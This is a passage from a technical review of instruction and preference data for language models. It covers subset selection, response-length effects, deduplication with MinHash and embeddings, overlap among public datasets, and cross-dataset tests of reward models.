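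RDS+ won with the help of samples from the test tasks, which random selection doesn't use. Ivison and colleagues take the Arena-Hard result as a sign that good sample prompts also prepare a model for tasks they don't represent. Their own results with Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B count against this, and suggest that selecting data for one target can remove examples that other tasks need. Selecting data to match Arena-Hard gave the best AlpacaEval score but an average of only 67.3, more than seven points below random selection. Selecting data to match the test tasks gave an average of 76.1.

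Selection has a clearer advantage when the target is known. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) presents DataMaster, which uses a language-model agent to select data for a developer's stated aim. It beat random choice in all 18 settings, by 3.5 to 9.9 points. But training on the full pool, which was 2 to 41 times larger than the subset, did better in six settings.

### Response length as a rival explanation

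Length can also affect the results when diversity-based selection methods are compared. Xia and colleagues found that choosing examples by length within clusters, in proportion to each cluster's size, gave Llama 3 an average of 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat. Both averages were higher than those from every random draw and every other method, but Qwen2 did not benefit from this approach.

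Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple properties of an example. These were its total length, the rarity of the words in its response, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, and the response ratio:

response ratio = tokens in the response / tokens in the prompt

For each property, they sorted the examples in Natural Instructions and in FLAN from low to high and cut the list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens. They trained Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each part. A high response ratio was the most reliable sign of useful data, judged mainly by how well the model predicted unseen responses. A language model's grades for the answers showed the same pattern but overlapped heavily.

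To find out which property mattered, the team removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest of FLAN by similarity in meaning. The middle part then no longer rivalled the top part. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for response ratio.

Much of this may arise because the budget counts prompt and response tokens alike. An example with 180 tokens of prompt and 20 of response uses as much of the budget as one with 50 and 150, but the second has 7.5 times as many response tokens, which provide most of the training signal. Necula and colleagues give a similar explanation. They also point out that a high ratio indicates tasks that call for a developed answer rather than a single letter in a multiple-choice test, so their three parts probably also differ in the kinds of task they contain.

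The experiment has no diversity measure, so it cannot compare response ratio with diversity. It also has no random subset and covers only early training, with one run per condition on a tenth of each dataset. Its main lesson for selection contests is that two subsets with the same number of examples, or even tokens, can give a model very different amounts to learn from. The length-matched comparison for H-MSAE partly addresses this problem, but few other contests include one.

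### Limits set by the pool

In another of Ivison and colleagues' experiments, RDS+ selected 10,000 examples for each test task, first from a random sample of 200,000 and then from all 5.8 million. The average score rose from 46.4 to 50.5, and the score on school maths problems rose from 20.9 to 33.9. The selection rule, subset size and training were the same, so the gain came from better matches in the larger pool. With random selection, the larger pool improved scores very little. With selection by perplexity, it lowered them, perhaps because a larger pool has more strange examples at the extremes.

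No selection rule can add a kind of prompt that the pool lacks. Neither facility location nor cluster divergence reveals such a gap, because both compare a subset only with the pool. The maths and coding problems that Zhang and colleagues used had such a gap, and scores on IFEval rose only when the team added examples from another dataset.

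## Audits of how much existing datasets repeat themselves

Many examples in a dataset may ask for the same thing, so its size can overstate its variety. Auditors measure this repetition by comparing the examples with one another and counting the matches, and the count depends on what they accept as a match.

### Finding copies and near-copies

Exact matching is the strictest test for duplicates. Software standardizes each example, for instance by removing extra spaces, then applies a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical texts always have the same fingerprint, so one pass through the data can find every copy.

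An auditor looking for duplicates has to decide which parts of each example to compare. CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool for preparing training data, compares the prompt and response together for instruction data, and the prompt and both responses together for preference data. Under this rule, a dataset that repeats every question sixteen times with different answers, like the final OpenThoughts dataset, could have no duplicates.

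MinHash finds texts with similar wording. It first breaks each text into short overlapping sequences, which the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls shingles. The measure of similarity is

Jaccard similarity = shingles in both texts / shingles in either text

If a shingle is a pair of neighbouring words, the prompt "Explain why the Roman Empire fell in three short paragraphs" has nine shingles. Here is how it compares with three other prompts.

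| Other prompt | Shingles in both | Shingles in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why the Roman Empire fell in three short sentences | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Explain why the Berlin Wall fell in three short paragraphs | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| What brought down ancient Rome? Keep it brief | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Comparing every pair of prompts is impractical in a large dataset, since a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash instead shortens the texts and then compares only likely matches. A hash function gives every shingle a random-looking number, and each text keeps only the smallest number among its shingles, called its minhash. Every shingle in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minhashes agree only if that shingle is in both texts. *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) explains that the probability of agreement therefore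 equals the texts' Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

The software then divides the signature into bands, for example 20 bands of 5 rows, with one number in each row. It treats two texts as a possible match only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

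At a similarity of 0.8, any one band agrees with a probability of about 0.33, and at least one of the 20 agrees with a probability of about 0.9996. At 0.5, those probabilities are about 0.03 and 0.47. MinHash will almost certainly flag the request for three sentences as a possible match, and has nearly an even chance of flagging the one about the Berlin Wall. A closer comparison can then rule out the second pair. But the software never compares similar texts that share no band, a drawback that Leskovec (2025) points out in slides for a Stanford course.

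Embedding-based detection compares meaning. The software converts each prompt, or each prompt with its response, into an embedding and looks up its nearest neighbours. If the cosine similarity of two embeddings exceeds a threshold, the software removes one of the two examples. An example configuration for CuratorKIT sets the threshold at 0.92, but the right value depends on the embedding model.

Auditors can calibrate the similarity threshold on pairs whose relationship they already know. *Agent-R²* (2026), which checks training tasks for overlap with test questions, reports a similarity of 0.93 for a paraphrase. In GDPval, a test of professional tasks, each prompt's similarity to its closest match among the other prompts averages only 0.46.

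### Removing too much or too little

All these methods can remove prompts that differ in an important way. "Three short paragraphs" and "three short sentences" differ by only one word, but a model must distinguish them to follow the instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues got better results by training on a wider range of sentence limits, but MinHash would classify prompts that differ only in such a limit as near-duplicates. Embedding-based methods can make the same mistake with maths and code, where Yang and colleagues found that examples with similar embeddings can contain very different information.

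Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of reasoning questions in six domains for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. In preliminary tests, embedding distance, Jaccard similarity and matching word sequences all tended to flag distinct questions as duplicates. Matching word sequences, for example, could confuse two different problems because they shared an opening or a template.

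They chose a more cautious rule, which removes a question only if its whole text appears inside a longer one. Even this rule can remove a question that isn't a duplicate. For example, "What is 12 + 5" appears inside "What is 12 + 5 × 3", but the answers are 17 and 27.

The opposite error is to keep prompts that ask for the same thing. MinHash cannot catch the request to explain briefly what brought down Rome, because it shares no word pairs with the original. It would miss a French translation for the same reason. Embeddings can catch both if the model handles paraphrases and both languages well, but a threshold of 0.95 would still miss a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.93.

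An audit's figure for repetition can therefore be too high or too low, and figures from different methods are not directly comparable.

### Instruction datasets with the same ancestors

Even with the cautious rule, Cheng and colleagues removed 27.2% of their maths questions and 7.5% of their coding questions. The maths questions came from three collections that had drawn on the same sources, including past papers from the AIME competition. The coding collections overlapped because they reused problems from practice sites such as LeetCode. Their summary table shows a 26.2% drop for code, but this also includes questions removed for other reasons.

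Such overlap is common because developers seldom write a dataset from scratch. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes current post-training datasets as a dense web in which most data derive from earlier collections. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the sources of 83 popular datasets from their documentation, and then the sources of those sources. The resulting map has 430 datasets and 971 links.

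They then looked for exact copies, counting two examples as copies only if the instruction, any input and the response all matched. In 17 of the 83 datasets, copies made up more than 1% of the examples.

| Dataset | Exact copies |
|---|---|
| open-instruct-v1 | 46.5% |
| opc-sft-stage2 | 28.0% |
| codeforces-cots | 23.1% |
| Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT | 19.9% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 6.1% |
| Fast-Math-R1-SFT | 5.3% |

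In open-instruct-v1, the copies arose because its developers included the same older dataset by more than one route. The Fast-Math-R1-SFT developers combined a maths dataset with a larger one that already contained it. Developers can avoid such mistakes by reading each source's documentation, provided it is complete.

The other 66 datasets had few or no exact copies, but their prompts may still repeat. The test misses any prompt that appears again with a new response, and developers often reuse old prompts with responses from a newer model. Cheng and colleagues compared only the questions, which is one reason their figure for maths is so much higher than most of these.

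Shared sources can also bring test questions into the training data. Li, Shang and colleagues found that Caco-1.3M, a dataset for mathematical reasoning, contained 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level maths. Its developers had added them indirectly, by using two collections that included the test. This repetition can distort research on breadth, because a new source may raise scores by adding the answers to the test.

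To reduce repetition, Li, Shang and colleagues built a dataset using only sources with no identifiable ancestor datasets, and removed near-duplicates with MinHash. Its 570,000 prompts had a Vendi score of 452. The instruction data for Tülu 3, with 939,000 examples, scored 376, and OpenThoughts 3, with 1.2 million, scored 133.

The comparison shows that larger datasets can be less diverse, but the difference in scores is weak evidence of duplication. Repeating every prompt sixteen times leaves the Vendi score unchanged, because each prompt keeps the same share of the dataset. OpenThoughts 3 more likely scored low because it covers only maths, code and science. Li, Shang and colleagues did not train any models on their dataset, so it is unclear whether its extra diversity is useful.

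### Training after removing similar examples

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how Ant Group removed repetitive examples from the data used to train Ling, its family of language models. The team started with one to two million instruction examples from people and public datasets, then used language models to generate many more. The generated data, especially for code, contained many similar responses, and the team worried that the model would overfit to them. They compared embeddings of the prompts and responses and removed the most similar examples. Removing about 10% to 20% of the data this way did not harm the model's core abilities.

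This suggests that those examples added little, but the report gives no scores and no comparison with removing 10% to 20% at random. Random removal might have been just as harmless, since random subsets did well in the comparisons of selection methods. The only benefit shown from removing repeats was a saving in computation. Guha and colleagues likewise gained little or nothing by removing close matches from their science questions.

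The Ling team also tried repeating prompts in preference data. They generated more responses to existing prompts by varying the randomness of the model's sampling, then used the larger dataset for DPO. Performance declined slightly, and they concluded that it is better to prioritise diverse and unique prompts.

Song and colleagues had found the opposite for preference data, but their added responses came from different models. Several samples from one model may differ so little that the preferred response is hardly better than the rejected one. The Ling experiment added no new prompts, so it is more direct evidence for avoiding this kind of repetition than for collecting new prompts.

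### Overlap and balance in preference data

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audits five public preference datasets. One, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only code. A language model sorted the prompts in the other four into twelve kinds of request, eight of which appear here.

| | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 272,898 pairs | over 60,000 prompts | 44,218 pairs | 10,681 prompts |
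| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Maths | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

These shares are approximate. A second breakdown in the same paper puts information seeking at 48.6% of TuluDPO and maths at 5.3%. Still, all four datasets contain many requests for information and few for editing or role playing, so combining them would not correct this imbalance.

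Editing prompts make up a larger share of HelpSteer than of TuluDPO, but HelpSteer has only about 300 of them, against more than 4,000 in TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of maths examples matters more than their share, because models trained on TuluDPO, which has about 46,000 maths pairs, did better at maths than those trained on ORPO, which has about 13,000. This was true on MATH, a set of competition problems, but both of the main models did better on easier school problems when trained on ORPO, so the extra maths pairs did not help consistently.

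The datasets also share prompts. TuluDPO includes data from UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts come from older collections such as ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and FLAN, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025). HelpSteer takes most of its prompts from ShareGPT, and Code-Preference-Pairs takes some from Evol-Instruct. Combining all five datasets therefore gives fewer distinct prompts than the sum of their prompt counts.

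Djuhera and colleagues combined the datasets into a smaller one called UltraMix. They removed poorly written and very easy prompts, as well as pairs in which a separate reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one. They also removed repeated prompts, even when the responses differed, because most of the differences were minor and stylistic. They then added back some maths, coding, information-seeking and reasoning pairs because the earlier steps had left too few.

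UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, but gave better results with all eight models tested. Across 14 tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.1 before preference training, 54.0 after training on TuluDPO and 56.0 after training on UltraMix. Its largest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That gain is hard to interpret because UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA.

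A smaller dataset can do better than a larger one, but the comparison doesn't show how much removing repeats contributed, because Djuhera and colleagues also changed the quality of the prompts, the accuracy of the labels and the mixture of tasks.

They also attribute an improvement between the last two versions of UltraMix, from 55.4 to 56.0 for Llama, to 3,000 added pairs for information seeking and reasoning. The published breakdown by source implies a larger change. Pairs from UltraFeedback fell from about 17,000 to 8,000, and pairs from TuluDPO rose from about 142,000 to 154,000. The improvement may therefore have had other causes.

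### Why models write similar prompts

Generating prompts with a language model is cheap, but the prompts tend to repeat the same subjects. If a developer sends the request "write a question that a user might ask" 10,000 times, the model starts from the same probabilities each time, with no record of its earlier answers. The most likely subjects therefore recur often, just as common requests make up much of a random sample of chatbot traffic. Choosing words more randomly can vary the phrasing without changing the subject much.

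Developers often try to prevent this by giving the model a different persona each time. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared two sets of persona-based prompts with two sets written by people. One of their measures, the compression ratio, is a text's original size divided by its compressed size, so it is higher for repetitive text. Another, self-repetition, measures how often long word sequences recur in different prompts.

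| Prompts | Source | Compression ratio | Variety of word sequences | Self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.95 |
| No Robots | People | 2.47 | 2.44 | 4.10 |
| PersonaHub | Model with personas | 2.84 | 2.00 | 5.73 |
| Tülu 3 | Model with personas | 3.20 | 1.51 | 6.96 |

The model-written prompts were more repetitive on all three measures and on another based on language-model embeddings. Part of the difference may come from the kind of prompt, since instructions with precise constraints tend to reuse phrases such as "no more than". The prompts were less varied than human-written ones despite the personas, but without a comparison to model-written prompts made without personas, the results don't show whether personas increased variety.

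Kambhatla and colleagues had two large models answer 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, a detailed persona, or a short version of it, such as "a PR manager". For the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, the compression ratio fell from 2.36 without a persona to 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. Just asking for an answer of limited length lowered it to 2.29. Personas therefore made the wording a little more varied, but the short personas achieved most of that effect.

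Jung and colleagues' experiment with maths problems also suggests that extra personas are a poor substitute for extra example problems, since changing the person in a word problem does not change the mathematics.

Another approach is to list the subjects first and ask the model for prompts about each one. This keeps the most likely subjects from dominating, but the prompts can only be as broad as the list. The missing features that Li, Wu and colleagues used to generate new examples served as such a list.

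Similarity filters remove repeats after generation. CuratorKIT, for instance, can keep the embeddings of accepted examples and reject anything too similar to them in later runs. Because such a filter does not steer the model towards new subjects, the developer may have to generate many prompts to get a few new ones.

### Duplicates for one model but not another

Whether two texts are duplicates can depend on the model that trains on them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this in pretraining in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They altered 1,000 web documents in ways that kept the meaning, such as changing the capitalisation or translating them into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradients of each document and its altered version to see whether the two would change a model's weights in similar ways.

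For weak models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation, and the gradients of a document and its translation were sometimes no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. For more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation were much more similar, so translations act more like copies as models improve.

Kazdan and colleagues express the effect as the number of independent examples that a dataset is worth:

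effective examples = n / ( 1 + ρ · (n − 1) / K )

Here n is the number of examples, K is the number of distinct meanings, all equally common, and ρ is the share of the gradient's variation that comes from meaning rather than wording. Suppose a million examples express 100,000 meanings in ten ways each. They are equivalent to about 500,000 independent examples for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 100,000 for a stronger model with ρ = 0.9.

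They also embedded about 190 million web documents to measure how often close matches occur. In samples of up to about a million documents, the typical similarity to the nearest neighbour rose at a predictable rate as the sample grew. Above ten million, it rose much faster. In a collection of model-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

To test the effect on performance, the team trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents, repeating the documents as needed. With the same pool, larger models lost more performance from the repetition than smaller ones. The team used exact copies because models small enough for the experiment do not treat translations as duplicates. The loss from paraphrases or translations in a large model is therefore extrapolated from these results.

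None of these experiments used instruction or preference data. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already recognises many paraphrases, so rewording prompts may add less for a strong model than for a weak one, though this would need a separate test.

### Repetition worth keeping

A prompt that appears ten times has roughly ten times the influence on training of one that appears once, so accidentally including a dataset twice roughly doubles the influence of its prompts. A few copies among plenty of other data may only waste computation, as the Ling team's result suggests, but Yang and colleagues found that models trained on many copies of a few examples did badly.

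Paraphrases can help when a model depends too much on how a request is worded. If every refund request in a dataset begins "I would like a refund", the model may learn to respond to that phrase and miss "Can I have my money back?" Kazdan and colleagues' gradients support this for weaker models, whose weights changed differently when a text was put in a different form. T0's poor results on prompts in an unfamiliar style also suggest that a model can be capable of a task but fail at it because of how the request is phrased. A filter that removed every paraphrase would remove the examples that teach a model to ignore such differences.

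Repetition can also come from real users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95 also count as repeats.

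Frequent requests deserve extra weight when a model will serve these users, and removing every repeat would make rare requests count as much as common ones. To see how much such data can help, the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, on about 166,000 examples each time. They measured how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard.

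| Share of Arena data in training | Preferred on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the success rate on Arena-Hard but did not help on MMLU's exam questions. The gain comes from every similarity between the data and the test, including subjects and style, so it does not isolate the effect of repeated prompts. A fairer test would compare training on the same Arena data with and without the repeats.

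Prompt frequencies that suit one group of users may not suit another. One released set of 33,000 Arena conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. Frequencies also change over time. The share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025.

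## Tests of reward models on prompts unlike their training data

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs they held back from its own dataset. The same people or models chose the prompts, wrote the responses and judged them for both the training and test pairs, so a pattern that holds only in that dataset will hold in the test set too. A reward model can rely on such a pattern, score well, and then fail on the prompts its users send.

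A cross-dataset test, which trains a reward model on one dataset and tests it on another, can expose simple shortcuts such as always choosing the longer response. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred response was the longer one in six public preference datasets. The share was 59% in Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, but only 34% in RAIL, which ranks responses by responsible-AI criteria. A model that always chose the longer response would therefore beat chance on held-out pairs from Anthropic Helpful but do much worse than chance on RAIL.

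### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two quantities that govern how well a reward model ranks new pairs. The first is the margin, the true gap in score between two responses to a prompt:

Δ(x; y, y′) = r\*(x, y) − r\*(x, y′)

r\* is the scoring function that the model should learn. If the model's estimate of the gap between two responses' r\* scores is off by less than the gap itself, the model still ranks the pair correctly. An error of 1.5 leaves the order unchanged when the true gap is 2, but it can reverse the order when the gap is 0.3.

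The second quantity is connectivity, which compares the training pairs with the test prompts. Let f and g be any two scoring functions that the model could learn. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

λ = average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs / variance of (f − g) over test responses

The variance is computed among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. If two functions agree on almost every training pair but differ widely on test responses, λ is close to zero, and the training data do little to determine which function the model learns.

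Suppose a score depends only on politeness and accuracy, and each response either has or lacks each quality. In 99 of every 100 training pairs, the responses differ only in politeness, and in the other pair they differ only in accuracy. If half the test responses are polite and half are accurate, independently of each other, the connectivity λ is 0.04. Splitting the training pairs evenly between the two qualities would raise λ to 2. But if all the test responses were equally accurate, λ would be 3.96 for the original pairs, because only politeness would matter. The same dataset can therefore prepare a model well for some prompts and badly for others.

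Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k² · λ)

D is a constant, and C depends on how flexible the reward model is and how many training pairs it has. C typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a halving of connectivity would take about four times as many pairs. For reward models that add up weighted features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, much like the task diversity ν in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound.

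The result assumes that the model can represent the true scores, and it gives only a lower limit on accuracy, so poor connectivity does not prove that a model will fail. In experiments with 16 artificial items, accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Making the rejected responses either very easy or very hard to tell from the preferred ones lowered connectivity. A dataset with a wide range of prompts could therefore have poor connectivity if its responses differ in too few ways.

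### The same number of pairs from four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then tried the idea on real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, trained a linear scoring layer on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested every version on UltraFeedback prompts. One of the four datasets, SHP, consists of Reddit posts with replies that users voted on.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
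|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins, but training on it gave better results than training on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since those two datasets emphasise safety while UltraFeedback contains mostly general instructions. A model can learn to score safe answers above dangerous ones by a wide margin without learning whether a correct but curt explanation is better than a friendly but vague one.

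All four models were trained on the same number of pairs, so dataset size cannot explain the eight-point spread. Connectivity explains only part of it, because HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, but no better accuracy. The similarity between UltraFeedback's training and test responses may have contributed as much to its win as its margins did. The researchers relabelled all the test pairs with an existing reward model, which removes one advantage of training on UltraFeedback but not this similarity.

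### Transfer among helpfulness and harmlessness datasets

Le and colleagues ran a larger set of cross-dataset tests, with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. As a reference, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's original labels. These are the accuracies for Llama.

| Training data | Pairs in training split | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on the other two test sets |
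|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 79.3 | Anthropic Helpful 61.0, UltraFeedback 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 72.6 | HelpSteer3 67.8, UltraFeedback 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 77.3 | HelpSteer3 71.3, Anthropic Helpful 64.7 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 72.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6, RAIL 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 89.3 | Anthropic Harmless 64.9, RAIL 81.2 |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 91.1 | Anthropic Harmless 70.2, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5 |

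The model trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 79.3 on its own test set to 61.0 on Anthropic Helpful. Even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.6 there, so about seven points of the drop come from a harder or noisier test and about twelve from training on a different dataset.

The average loss across Llama and Qwen models was 5.2 points when measured this second way, against a model trained on the target dataset. The published scores give an average loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The losses probably differ because helpfulness involves more kinds of judgement than harmlessness, but the label standards in the harmlessness datasets may instead agree more closely with each other.

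Models trained on other harmlessness data outperformed the PKU-SafeRLHF model on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. The RAIL model beat it by seven points, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. Noisy labels in PKU-SafeRLHF's training split could explain this result, but the experiment does not test this. Dataset size also predicted transfer poorly among the helpfulness datasets. Anthropic Helpful has over twice as many pairs as UltraFeedback, but training on UltraFeedback gave better results on HelpSteer3 with both Llama and Qwen.

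The study mainly examined weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. The small model, with one or two billion parameters, learned from half of each dataset and then labelled the other half for the 8-billion-parameter model.

On the dataset they were trained on, the larger models trained on weak labels scored an average of 1.0 point below those trained on the original labels. On other datasets, they scored 6.4 points below models trained on the target dataset. Models trained on the original labels also fell 5.2 points short, so most of the gap came from changing datasets and only 1.2 points came from the weak labels.

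Le and colleagues reduced the added loss to 0.2 points with a method called ANCHOR, which penalises large changes in the model's internal representation of responses. When the models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR raised Llama's accuracy from 54.4 to 61.2, but Qwen's fell from 59.4 to 56.8. Changing the training method can therefore sometimes improve transfer without any new prompts.

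The losses also affected a practical use of reward models, picking the best of four answers to a prompt. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best answer to UltraFeedback prompts 53.6% of the time. The Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful picked the best answer to the same prompts 45.2% and 44.2% of the time, respectively.

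Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses and labelling change together in these tests. For Anthropic Helpful, people chose between two replies; for HelpSteer3, several annotators graded each pair; and for UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the responses. If GPT-4 and human annotators disagree about what counts as helpful, a reward model trained on one set of judgements will lose accuracy on the other, however many kinds of prompt it has seen.

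### Unfamiliar prompts and responses during reinforcement learning

The range of prompts a reward model can judge well can limit what developers can teach an assistant. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-Cascade* that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable, and sometimes made it collapse. They therefore took the assistant's prompts from that training data. They also removed maths prompts, which had lowered the score on AIME 2025 by 2% in early runs. Larger reward models performed better on material unlike their training data, which suggests that model size can make up for some missing coverage.

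A reward model can still be inaccurate on familiar prompts, because the assistant's responses change as it trains. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a large reward model as the judge in place of humans, so that the results could be checked against the true preferences. An 8-billion-parameter assistant trained directly on the judge's scores beat its earlier version on 78.6% of test prompts. Another, trained on the scores of a reward model that had learned from the judge's preferences, did so on only 57.3%.

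The training and test prompts came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Even so, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. The assistant had come to produce responses that the learned model overrated, and a wider range of prompts would not necessarily have corrected those ratings.

### Prompts that change which answer is best

Cross-dataset tests change the prompts and responses together, while *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the responses fixed and changes only the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model compared the four and wrote a prompt for each one that would make that response the best choice. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so there are twelve prompts per item.

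One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". A prompt that asks for a precise legal definition calls for the terse, formal response, while a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the long, casual one. A reward model that ignored the prompt would give each response the same score under every prompt. Whichever style it favoured, it would choose the best of the four responses exactly 25% of the time and rank 50% of pairs correctly.

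The strongest dedicated reward model among the 24 systems tested, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and chose the best response 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, did about as well when asked to rank all four responses (69.8% and 49.3%). A Tülu 3 model trained with DPO, whose word probabilities can serve as a reward score, scored only 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above a model that ignores the prompt.

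Paraphrasing the prompts caused further errors. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt in 58.0% of cases. Qwen3-235B did so in 16.3% of cases, so its judgements were much less stable even though its accuracy was similar.

These results suggest that preference data need to include prompts for which a short or casual answer wins. If formal, detailed answers win for every kind of prompt in a dataset, a reward model can fit the data by scoring style alone. But Zhou and Li did not train any models, so they did not test whether adding such prompts would help. Their data are also synthetic and entirely in English, and the test covers only preferences about style.

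### Adding millions of pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to build the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In experiments on an earlier version with 16 million pairs, they compared adding curated data with adding uncurated data.

In the first stage, the researchers collected about a million pairs over eight rounds. People checked some labels with search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. In each round, the researchers also looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model ranked wrongly. The table gives average benchmark scores.

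| Treatment of the pairs | Initial score | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and the reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over its initial version. Curated data, which had better labels, continued to improve it, with the largest gains in this stage.

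This experiment varies both label quality and topic range, so it cannot show how much topic range contributed. Curation corrected labels, removed pairs and influenced the choice of later pairs. The results suggest that label quality was the main factor, because the best dataset in the table reused many rejected pairs, changing only which response counted as better.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues isolated label quality more carefully by having the same annotators label three sets of pairs with similar mixtures of tasks. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidance about what a good answer to each prompt required, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. Liu and colleagues did not test different mixtures of tasks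 with labels of the same quality.

A separate reward model was trained on each of about 40 public datasets, and another on all of them combined. The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the average score over seven benchmarks, and the third gives the score on one of them, a test of human preferences drawn from Chatbot Arena.

| Training data | Average | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
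| Preference mixture for OLMo 2 1B | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| AceCodePair, 300,000 coding pairs | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 comparisons | 61.7 | 69.4 |
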